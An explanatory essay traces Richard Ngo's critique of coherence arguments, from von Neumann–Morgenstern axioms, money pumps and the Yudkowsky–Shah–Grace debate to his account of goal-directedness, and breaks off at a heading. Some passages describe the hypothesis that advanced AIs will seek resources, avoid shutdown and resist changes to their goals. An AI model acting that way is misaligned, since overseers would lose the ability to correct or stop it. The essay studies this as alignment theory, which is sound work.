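# Richard Ngo's skepticism about coherence as a concept for real-world AI agents

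## The argument Ngo set out to question: from rational preferences to AI behaviour

Richard Ngo is an independent AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. Decision theorists define "coherence" for preferences between gambles. Ngo doubts that the term means anything useful when applied to an AI acting over time in the real world.

Ngo set out his doubt about coherence in a 2019 essay on his blog, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, which joined an existing debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that a sufficiently optimised AI will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had replied that everything looks like one. Following either argument requires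 some mathematics from the 1940s.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The mathematics starts from a set of outcomes. An outcome is whatever an agent's preferences are about: a piece of fruit, a sum of money, a state of the world. Outcomes exclude one another, so only one of them can happen. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions, or axioms, on the way an agent compares lotteries:

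- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. There is no pair on which it has no view.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when the same third possibility dilutes both. A coin flip between X and Z beats a coin flip between Y and Z.
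- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z with a high enough chance of X beats Y, and some gamble with a high enough chance of Z is worse than Y. Nothing is so good or so terrible that the faintest chance of it swamps everything else.

An agent whose preferences obey all four is coherent in the formal sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this is the case if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes o₁, o₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is the average

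p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Yudkowsky gives an example with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade your apple for a fair coin flip that gets you an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the 1 you get from keeping the apple, so an expected utility maximiser accepts. This choice is easy because both prizes are worth more than an apple. If tails got you only one plum, you could end up worse off, but the expected utility would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the maximiser would still accept.

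The utility numbers only summarise the agent's choices, so doubling them all, or adding a million to each, would not change its behaviour. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything either. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who thinks it obscene to put a price on a life, and who moves his budget around until he can find no way to save more people. If he approves every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, his decisions fit a price of $510,000 and equally one of $590,000, though he may have neither figure in mind. In this sense, expected utility theory describes agents as if they were maximising expected utility, and much of the later disagreement is about how much one can learn about an agent from that description.

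### Money pumps

The usual argument for why a person or a machine should obey the axioms is that those who break them can lose things they value and get nothing back. The standard illustration is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but poorer.

Yudkowsky's version, which he adapted from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is about taxis. A traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and will pay $50 for a ride to whichever city she likes better than the one she is in. From San Francisco she pays $50 to reach San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and $50 more to return to San Francisco. She has spent $150 to end up where she started, and may well repeat the trip. Her preferences run in a circle, so they break transitivity, and no assignment of numbers to the three cities could represent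 them. Her strategy is "dominated", meaning that another available strategy, in this case staying at home, is better in one respect she cares about and worse in none.

A subtler money pump works against agents whose preferences violate independence. Most people offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. But when the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the chance at $5 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m), and doubling both sides gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first.

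To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play one of the first pair of gambles, chosen by a switch that starts on the certain $1 million. Before the flip, you have a 50% chance of $1 million, and you pay a penny to move the switch to the larger prize. The coin lands tails. You are then choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

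These stories are persuasive, but they are not part of the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obeying the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, and their result doesn't cover losses or exploitation. The further claim that anyone who can't be represented this way is liable to pursue dominated strategies needs its own defence, and in 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes it. He focused mainly on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after you add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent between the two, the dollar would make her prefer the egg, so her preferences have a gap. Yet she can avoid every money pump that relies on this gap by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. The main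 reply came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who reversed his own view of four years earlier in *Why Not Subagents?*. He argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can commit itself in advance to a more complete set, and will do strictly better by its original preferences if it does. If Wentworth is right, agents have an incentive to fill the gaps, but that incentive comes from what they could gain by committing themselves, not from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

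### From costly preferences to coherent machines

In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky bases the first premise of his argument about AI on the money pumps. The premise is that an incoherent agent will sooner or later act in ways that leave it worse off by its own standards, as with the $150 spent on taxis.

The next premise is that strong and general optimisation removes losses of this kind when they are easy to see. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves open what does the optimising. The agent may notice that it is wasting money and change its behaviour, or its programmers may notice and change it for their own reasons. A reinforcement learning process, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, will tend to weaken behaviour that wastes resources, and natural selection does much the same in animals. This can happen without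 anyone knowing decision theory or objecting to circular preferences as irrational, as long as particular losses get noticed as losses.

From these premises Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently optimised agent will appear coherent to us. The qualifier "to us" matters because he does not think that any real agent could be perfectly coherent. For example, a mathematician or a machine might give a low probability that a certain theorem is true, then a higher probability that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers conflict, since two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone, but a thinker with finite computing power cannot foresee every such conflict. Yudkowsky therefore expects only that humans will be unable to predict any large violation in advance. His reasoning is that the agent can also find any violation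 simple enough for us to foresee, and that a violation big enough for us to care about harms the agent enough to be worth fixing.

Yudkowsky himself listed the gaps in this argument. Some kinds of incoherence might not harm the agent, in which case nothing would remove them. Some minds might be built in ways that avoid the pressure to become coherent, and there might be a better decision theory that nobody has found. The argument also moves from "we cannot name a violation" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent". Yudkowsky called this step implicit and knew of no counterexample to it.

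The argument also depends on the condition "sufficiently optimised", since an agent might be powerful without meeting it. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) gave two reasons to expect that the condition will usually hold, each sufficient on its own: the practical routes to a powerful agent involve a lot of optimisation, and an agent that became powerful by another route would go on to optimise itself. The exception they describe is a system that people make powerful by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power, and then somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for human survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation. Readers who thought he had derived the behaviour of superintelligence from mathematics alone had missed this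 estimate, which is well short of certainty.

The argument matters for AI risk because, if it is right, it lets us predict the behaviour of AIs that nobody has built yet. If advanced AIs will be expected utility maximisers whatever their design, the usual prediction is that they will seek resources, avoid being switched off, and stop anyone from changing their goals, since doing so helps with a wide range of goals. A small mistake in the utility function could then be a catastrophe. The argument also narrows the options for making AI safe. If competence fixes everything about an agent except its utility function, designers can influence only the utility function, and a plan that relies on the AI staying incoherent has to withstand every pressure towards coherence. Yudkowsky was more cautious than some of his readers about relying on the argument. On the Arbital page he advised that no safe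 method of development should depend on the assumption that an advanced agent will become coherent, unless there are further safeguards.

### Shah's objection: every behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Shah accepted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, but he pointed out that this does not rule out any behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that an agent acts three times, going left (L) or right (R) each time, so there are eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If the agent does LRL, it has maximized a utility function that gives LRL a score of 1 and the other seven histories a score of 0. Under that function, a plan with an even chance of producing LRL would have had an expected utility of only 0.5, and a plan certain to produce any other history would have had 0.

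The agent's preferences also satisfy the axioms. Every history has a number, so any two can be compared and the preferences contain no cycles. If the agent ranks lotteries by their average score, independence and continuity hold automatically. If the agent had done RRR instead, we would have given the 1 to RRR. We could do the same for any of the eight things the agent could have done, so knowing beforehand that it would maximise expected utility would not help us predict which one it would do. The same method works for a hundred steps, where the number of histories has 31 digits.

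Shah's own construction covers an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history. The utility function gives 1 point for each step where the agent follows its policy and 0 for each step where it does not. Over three steps, an agent that always follows its policy earns 3 points, and one that departs from it earns fewer.

The trick works because we can choose what counts as an outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result holds for any set of outcomes, and Shah took outcomes to be trajectories, which are complete histories of the world. Outcomes could instead be world-states, which are complete snapshots of the world at one instant, and Shah agreed that the theorem can then be more informative. But he saw no reason to assume that an AI would have preferences over snapshots, and he thought that utility functions over them leave out some of what we are interested in.

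Shah therefore separated expected utility maximisation from goal-directedness, the informal idea of a system that pursues outcomes of its own across many situations. A robot that twitches at random because its motors are wired to a random number generator maximises the utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. It will not gather resources in order to twitch more, and if it breaks down, that function also rewards breaking down at that moment. Nor can anyone run a money pump on it, because it has no goals. Shah concluded that fears about expected utility maximisers are really about goal-directed agents, and that the theorem gives no reason to think an intelligent agent must be one.

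He later made the same point with a thought experiment about a universe without chance, where an AI can foresee everything. With no lotteries to compare, almost all that remains of the axioms is transitivity. If a powerful AI would be dangerous in our universe, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too. Yet hardly anyone would believe that it would take over the world merely because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, so the danger has to come from its goals.

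An obvious objection is that nobody is going to build a superintelligent twitching robot. Training rewards results, so a system that ran in circles for its own sake would score badly and not survive training. Shah agreed, and he too thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. His point was that this argument depends on engineers, incentives and training methods, and could turn out differently for different kinds of system. Some critics complained that he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made, since Yudkowsky was describing how an agent that already has goals must behave to avoid defeating itself. That is a fair reading of the taxi example, which assumes that the traveller wants to keep her money. But it also concedes Shah's point, because it assumes from the start that the agent has goals.

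Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accepted Shah's logic but maintained that coherence arguments still point to some pressure towards goal-directedness. Ngo had already broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, though he found the issue more complex than Shah had presented it. He also pointed out that the taxi rides look irrational only if the traveller doesn't like round trips.

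## 2019: why observed behaviour cannot be called coherent or incoherent

Ngo's remark about round trips is part of a longer argument, in which he looked for a definition of coherence that would let someone watch an agent act and then say whether it was coherent. He tried two definitions and found that neither ruled out any behaviour.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* exists in two versions. The blog version, dated 11 February 2019, keeps Ngo's original framing. In a note added later, he says he is no longer confident that its definitions are useful, though he stands by the general argument. He heavily rewrote the version on an online forum because he had noticed problems that made the post much less coherent. Both versions reach the same conclusion, but some of the arguments appear in only one.

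### A theorem about a single moment

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment. Outcomes are mutually exclusive, so once one has happened, the axioms don't limit what the agent wants next. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about other prizes. The preferences are also hypothetical, because they cover every pair of lotteries that anyone could offer, most of which nobody ever will.

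Yudkowsky, however, claimed that optimised agents will appear coherent to us, which is a claim about behaviour we can observe over time. The forum version adds that the theorem's lotteries have fixed, known odds, while real agents act on their own estimates. Ngo concluded that the theorem's notion of coherence has no clear meaning for an agent we only observe, and that Yudkowsky's argument needs a new definition.

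Suppose the agent from Shah's objection that went left, right, left (LRL) prefers LRL to LLL, LLL to RRR, and RRR to LRL. These preferences are circular, like the taxi traveller's. But the agent can only live through one history, so we only ever see LRL. If it is a computer program, we could restart it from a saved copy and watch what it does in other circumstances. That would only tell us more about its policy, and Shah had already shown how to find a utility function for any policy.

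### Two ways to add time

Ngo next looked for outcomes that make sense for an agent that makes repeated choices. The forum version uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action that moves it from its current state to a new one, possibly with an element of chance. The real world fits this model if each state is a world-state. The agent's preferences could be about states or about trajectories.

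The blog version has a more exact definition for states. Each state s has a fixed value of its own, v(s). Its total value, V(s), also includes what the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = v(s) + the expected V of the next state, under the best available action

An agent is coherent if, under some such set of values, it has always taken the action with the highest expected total value.

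By this definition the taxi traveller is incoherent. Let c be the value she places on $50, and suppose she could always have stayed where she was. She pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, so V(San Jose) must be greater than V(San Francisco) + c. The next ride requires V(Berkeley) to be greater than V(San Jose) + c, and the ride home requires V(San Francisco) to be greater than V(Berkeley) + c. Together, these inequalities require V(San Francisco) to be greater than V(San Francisco) + 3c, which is impossible.

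If her preferences are about trajectories, there is no contradiction. She may like histories in which she travels in a circle enough to pay $150 for one. Or she may like San Jose best in the first hour, Berkeley in the second and San Francisco in the third. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky was not thinking of trajectories, since he used the loop as an example of incoherence. A later post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, also takes Yudkowsky's article to be about agents with preferences over future states of the world.

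### Why trajectories excuse everything

Shah's objection applies to preferences over trajectories, since some utility function always favours the trajectory the agent followed. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because we still see only one trajectory. In the forum version, Ngo called this a decisive objection to claims that agents will appear coherent in this sense.

Preferences over trajectories can still be useful to a designer who chooses them. Thornley (2025) treats a trajectory as roughly the life of an artificial agent, and explores agents that have no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, in the hope that they would not resist shutdown. But a designer who specifies an agent's preferences already knows them, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting what an observer would see.

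*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a later post, argues that Shah's objection doesn't bear on coherence, because the question was always whether a system maximises a utility function over "some specific stuff", not over anything whatsoever. The post's theorem is about utility over the final state alone. It needs this restriction because, if we could also freely choose rewards for earlier steps, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each thing the agent does by enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

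So the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about the restriction. A theorem about agents that care only about final states applies to an AI only if the AI also cares only about final states. Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about states, and he knew of no compelling argument that an advanced AI's preferences would be.

### What states leave out

Ngo also thought that preferences over states were a poor model of people. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world is enough to determine whether they succeeded, because by 3019 every record of who read the book in 2500 may have vanished, or someone may have forged one.

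Shah gave Ngo another example in correspondence. A musician wants to play a great song all the way through, and would not be satisfied with playing the final note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Including her memories in the snapshot does not solve the problem, because a false memory can be exactly like a true one.

One could reply that the snapshot does contain the past, because quantum mechanics seems to imply that the laws of physics are reversible. The exact present state of the universe would then be enough to work out whether anyone opened the book in 2500. Ngo answered that our expectations about AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics. Besides, if every snapshot contains its whole history, preferences over states have the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

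Many moral views also concern more than the state of the world at one instant. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise cares about how a result came about as well as the result. Ngo therefore thought trajectories better describe what matters to deontologists, who judge actions by rules, and to virtue ethicists, who judge them by character. Almost everyone reasons in these ways some of the time. He made the same point about Eric Drexler's proposal to develop advanced AI as a collection of services, each with limits on its time and resources. You can't tell from a single snapshot whether a service stayed within those limits.

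The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has described an odd consequence of adding up the values of successive states, as the blog version's formula does. Suppose a short, happy life has 10 stages worth 10 each, and a long, barely tolerable life has 1,000 stages worth 0.2 each. The totals are 100 and 200, so the agent has to choose the long life, though preferring the short one is surely not irrational. The choice also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If we subtract 1 from every stage, the totals become 90 and −800, and the agent has to choose the short life instead. In the original theorem, subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't affect the agent's choices.

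A commenter on the forum gave a reason to expect agents to have preferences over states after all. The further off an agent's goal is, the more of its actions are only means to an end, and the less it should care about how it gets there. This is plausible for an AI whose only aim is to eliminate a disease within fifty years. But the argument depends on the AI having a distant goal, which the axioms do not imply. Some distant goals, such as the thousand-year book, are also not about states.

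In the blog version, Ngo also points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, a difficulty he dropped from the rewrite. People's goals change, sometimes by choice and sometimes through blackmail or brain damage. If the traveller's tastes changed between rides, her choices would not conflict. Ngo didn't think this mattered much for advanced AI, since the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it has to lose if its wants change.

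A commenter thought that Ngo had still conceded too little. An agent that foresees a change in its goals could trade with its future self and merge the two utility functions, which seems strictly better than leaving them in conflict. For example, an agent that wants paintings now, but knows it will want only sculptures next year, might otherwise spend all its money on paintings and later sell them at a loss. Ngo admitted that he hadn't considered this. The argument is good when the agent can foresee the change and bind itself to a compromise. But it only supports the view that an advanced agent's utility function will be stable, which Ngo had already accepted, and a stable utility function can still be defined over trajectories.

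### Nobody returns to the same state

Even if preferences are about states, the traveller's choices can't reveal a contradiction, because she never returns to the state she started from. She is slightly older and has $150 less, she remembers the trip, the sun has moved, and she may be sunburnt. In the blog version, Ngo calls her starting state F and her final state F′. She chose San Jose over F, Berkeley over San Jose, and F′ over Berkeley. These preferences don't form a cycle, and many utility functions fit them. The same is true of any series of choices, since an agent never faces exactly the same options twice.

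People usually ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would conclude that your preferences are incoherent, even though the second offer would leave you with an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. We also don't treat two outcomes as different just because the static on a television has a different pattern. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about the static.

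We can't tell the agent to ignore all small differences, because some of them matter. Someone who leaves a good restaurant to look at a worse one, and then comes back, has learned something. Her trip looks like a pointless loop if we leave her memories out of the state, but if we include them, she never returns to the same state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* has the same problem. A commenter on that post pointed out that an agent can face the same choice twice only if different paths lead to the same state, which never happens if each state includes its own history.

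### Indifference and strange beliefs

The forum version includes an objection about indifference that is missing from the blog version. An agent with two equally good options can take either without being irrational. If all outcomes are equally good to an agent, it can rationally ride taxis in circles until it runs out of money, because each ride is as good as anything else it could have done. Total indifference therefore makes any behaviour coherent, even when preferences are about states. Ngo thought it unrealistic that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to most of the effects of its actions, so we could exclude preferences with too much indifference, but we would then have to decide how much is too much.

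One commenter replied that ties are rare. If you pick a reward function at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two trajectories tie for best is zero, just as two random real numbers between 0 and 1 are almost certain to differ. Excluding ties is therefore less arbitrary, though the commenter granted that some subjectivity remains and that this doesn't solve the other problems Ngo raised. But people's actual goals are not much like random draws. A doctor who cares only about whether her patient recovers will be indifferent between many trajectories that differ only in what she wears.

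In the forum version, Ngo also considers agents with imperfect information. We can only require a coherent agent to take the action it believes is best, not the one that is in fact best. But we can't deduce its beliefs from its behaviour or, in general, read them off its internal workings. The closest Ngo could get was to call an agent coherent if there is some set of initial beliefs and some coherent set of preferences such that it always takes the action it believes is best, assuming it updates its beliefs correctly on new evidence.

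This definition doesn't exclude any behaviour either. The traveller might hate taxis and love money, but believe that a stranger will give her $1 million for completing the loop. If she completes it, gets nothing and sets off again, perhaps she believed all along that the prize was for a hundred loops. As long as we observe a limited number of actions, some set of initial beliefs will justify them all. We could require the initial beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no consensus on what that means.

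### Attempts to rescue the claim

By the end of the forum version, the claim that optimised agents will appear coherent comes with several qualifications. We have to sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, leave out features that extend over time, and assume that the agent has reasonable initial beliefs and is not indifferent between too many options. The qualified claim may well be true, but no one has proved it. Ngo's complaint was that the standard arguments rest on mathematics, and these qualifications have no mathematical definition.

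One commenter thought Ngo was asking for too much rigour, since nobody expects a superintelligent AI to waste its money on taxis, whether or not we can formalise why. The commenter argued that the right set of outcomes must be broader than states but narrower than trajectories, which would permit visibly stupid behaviour. Their best guess was that the theorem would still have worrying implications for this intermediate set. A reply in the same thread pointed out that nobody had argued that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions fail. Another added that behaviour is only "stupid" relative to a goal, and that an agent whose goal is to follow a moral rule might do best by violating the axioms.

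Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, tried to define the set of outcomes in between. He proposed counting two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Dai noted that decision theorists often use coarse outcomes of this kind. For example, a training process might penalise a robot for draining its battery, but it is unlikely to distinguish one random sequence of twitches from another. Both sequences count as the same outcome, so no utility function over these outcomes can give its highest score to only one of them.

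Dai's proposal gives the claim some content again, but less than it seems to. The twitching robot's history still falls into one of his groups, and we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to that group and 0 to the others. The robot maximises that function, although a different sequence of twitches would have done just as well. To show that the robot is incoherent, we would also have to assume that it wants something optimisation processes tend to favour, such as a full battery.

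Ngo replied to Dai that this kind of information has to come from somewhere other than coherence. He quoted Shah's point that only empirical facts about humans, or about whatever processes build agents, rule out really weird utility functions. Ngo said that if we argue from empirical facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much. Dai still thought that a reasonable interpretation of Yudkowsky's claim escaped Shah's criticism, and he asked what larger conclusion Yudkowsky had meant to draw from it. Dai's interpretation does make the claim meaningful, but to apply it to a particular AI, we would have to know what the AI's training process can distinguish and what it rewards. By then we would already know most of what we wanted to learn, without the theorem.

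Ngo proposed that we stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and talk about Shah's "goal-directedness" instead. This term is subjective too, and two people might disagree about whether a chess program has goals. Ngo preferred it because it is more openly subjective and doesn't rule out any goals humans actually have, including writing the book and playing the song.

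## 2020 and 2021: goals without utility functions, and the debate with Yudkowsky

The term Ngo recommended in 2019, "goal-directedness", only named an intuition. In his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*, he tried to work out what goal-directedness consists of. The report is about the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will gain too much power over humans.

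The usual reason to expect this, set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was that power helps with a wide range of goals. Ngo pointed out that this argument only applies to agents whose goals are large enough for power to help, and who would keep seeking it even when that led to extreme results. He doubted that humans were a good guide to whether AIs will be like this, because evolution gave us a direct drive towards power. Humanity took over the world because many people each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further, and nobody had to plan centuries ahead.

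### Three accounts of goals that Ngo rejected

Ngo distinguished an agent's own goals from its "design objectives", which are what evolution or a designer selected it to do well. Insects help run complex societies without understanding them, and a trading program could accumulate a fortune without having a goal of becoming powerful. To predict what an AI will do in a new situation, we need to know its own goals, if it has any. Ngo considered three existing accounts of what it means to have a goal.

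Ngo dismissed expected utility maximisation for the reason he had given in 2019, that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" seemed more useful to him. Taking this stance means treating a system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. This works well for a chess program, because we already know it is designed to win, but less well for a neural network with a trillion parameters, because we don't know which desires to start from.

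Both accounts also work poorly for agents that pursue a goal badly. If a beginner at chess gives away her queen, we can't tell from the move alone whether she wanted to lose it. Ngo concluded that we have to look at how a system thinks as well as what it does.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had proposed a definition of this kind in their paper on learned optimisation, calling a system an "optimizer" if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Ngo thought this was a promising start, but he wasn't sure that anything is explicitly represented in a human brain. The definition also doesn't distinguish people who plan ahead from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments.

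### Agency as a matter of degree

Ngo's alternative was a list of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very good model of physics might not include itself at all.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might only ever consider which subproblem to solve next.
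- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also follow rules.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change, and doesn't just repeat a pattern.

A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Even a system with all six might not be dangerous, since its goal might be to remain subordinate to humans.

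In this list, "coherence" means the degree to which the parts of an agent work towards the same plan, rather than obedience to the axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who sets an alarm for six o'clock and turns it off when it rings has a low degree of coherence in this sense. In 2019 Ngo had found no behaviour that the formal sense could exclude. The new sense does exclude things, but only because it concerns the agent's internal workings. When a commenter asked whether a coherent agent must keep one goal for ever, Ngo answered that it has to keep it for more than a few minutes.

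The same commenter thought that the first three abilities together amounted to Hubinger's optimizer, because an agent that compares outcomes must have something to compare them by, and Ngo had not explained what that is. Ngo replied that his definition requires an agent to represent the values of its choices, not an objective function, but admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The commenter had identified a real gap, because Ngo had divided agency into parts without explaining how an agent judges which outcome is best, which was the part that most needed explaining.

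### Goals made from concepts

His partial answer was that an agent's goals are made from whatever concepts it has. These concepts may be about outcomes in the world, but also about rules or the agent's own thinking.

When an AI applies a concept to new situations, a goal based on that concept can extend to those situations too. An AI that earned rewards for gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible, even in the real world. Evolution never selected humans for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to them. Ngo therefore thought that AIs could acquire large ambitions that nobody had trained them to have.

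But a goal might not stretch in this way. A commenter brought up the familiar story of an AI that receives a modest goal, such as making paperclips, and takes over the world to achieve it. Ngo objected that the story leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose we reward an AI whenever it solves a maths problem, and all it can do during training is think. It might learn to want the problem solved by any means possible, or to want to solve it by thinking, and its behaviour in training would be consistent with either goal.

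Ngo gave the example of someone who wants a coffee and could order ten in case one order goes missing. If that raised her chance of getting a coffee from 98% to 99%, a utility function that assigned 1 to having a coffee and 0 to everything else would favour ordering ten. Most people order one, and not always to save money. They are trying to get a coffee rather than to maximise the probability of having one. Ngo was unsure which way of thinking AIs would learn by default.

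The commenter who had raised the problem of the optimizer in disguise suggested that one could still describe the coffee drinker with a utility function, by defining outcomes in terms of her concepts and grouping together those she doesn't distinguish. This resembles Wei Dai's earlier proposal about coarse outcomes. Ngo liked the idea of grouping outcomes, but thought calling the result a utility function would give "an illusion of mathematical transparency". The mathematics doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding out what the agent's concepts are and how they will extend to new cases.

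Ngo also denied that agency comes automatically with intelligence. He argued that the six abilities have to develop during training, and won't appear unless something selects for them. He cited Moravec's paradox as evidence. This is the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. By that reasoning, the ability to do scientific research might be easier to build into an AI than desires, which evolved much earlier. He could imagine a language model answering questions that no human can answer while having none of the six abilities, much as the human visual system does useful work without goals.

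Ngo also gave reasons to expect that developers would select for agency. In a complex simulated environment, agents that think ahead do better, especially when they have rivals. An AI that runs a company must weigh consequences years away. A system that aims to help its users understand the world may be more useful than one that only gives accurate answers. If several training methods work, Ngo expected economic pressure to favour those that produce the most agentic AIs. An AI that could modify itself would also have an incentive to become more agentic. He had replaced the formal argument for dangerous AI with one about training and economic incentives, which could be just as worrying.

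### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) defended the formal argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, pointing out that Shah had shown only that coherence makes no behaviour impossible. Coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Her other objection was that looking coherent isn't enough. She imagined an assistant program that offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a better one that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and can't attend the morning classes, when you could have had the ordinary membership for $5. An observer could say that the program prefers exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants you to have a good membership and keep your money, and weighs these aims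 differently each time it compares two options, then it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace knew that it isn't obvious what "actually wants" means for a program. To show that two things can behave alike but differ inside, she described two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

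The pressure to resolve such conflicts could come from the agent itself, from its makers, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace guessed that this pressure would usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less effort getting them. A company that changes its chief executive and strategy every week gets less done than one that sticks to a single plan.

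She didn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument doesn't obviously apply to something with no preferences. Shah accepted most of this version of the argument. He agreed that an agent that weakly has goals may have reason to become one that strongly has them, and said he had been arguing against the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

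### Health points

Ngo's reply to Grace was more radical than Shah's because it questioned the meaning of her claim rather than its truth. He said he didn't know what it meant to claim that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and he didn't think anyone else did either. Grace had tried to get beyond behaviour by appealing to preferences inside the agent. But in a footnote she suggested that a preference is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This also defines preferences in terms of behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again.

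Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. A character who takes damage loses points, and dies at zero. We could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, for example that it is always good to have more. Health points clearly have something to do with health, since real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a real person has a number of health points or that the theorems apply to her.

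A commenter who loved the analogy used it to argue against Ngo. If someone proved that the best way for doctors to decide which patients to treat first was to give each patient points, subtracting similar amounts for similar injuries, the commenter said, that would be a great advance in our understanding of health, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a system would be valuable if it helped doctors set priorities, and compared it to the use of utilities in economics. But he worried about a doctor who tries to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Building a liver requires knowledge of cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and health points don't exist at that level. Similarly, he thought that anyone designing an AGI needs to understand concepts, instincts and desires, and that people neglected these because they believed they could talk about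 utilities instead.

The triage example shows that a concept can be useful before anyone can define it precisely, and Ngo's first reply to Grace was too demanding on this point. Even without a theory of preferences, we understand that the problem in the second car is two people working towards different ends, which is a lack of coherence in the sense of Ngo's own 2020 list. Grace gave good reasons to expect pressure towards that kind of unity, but she needs a further argument to get from there to a single utility function over all outcomes. Her example of the red and blue balls doesn't supply one, because it already assumes that the agent is trading in a currency we recognise.

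### Paths through time

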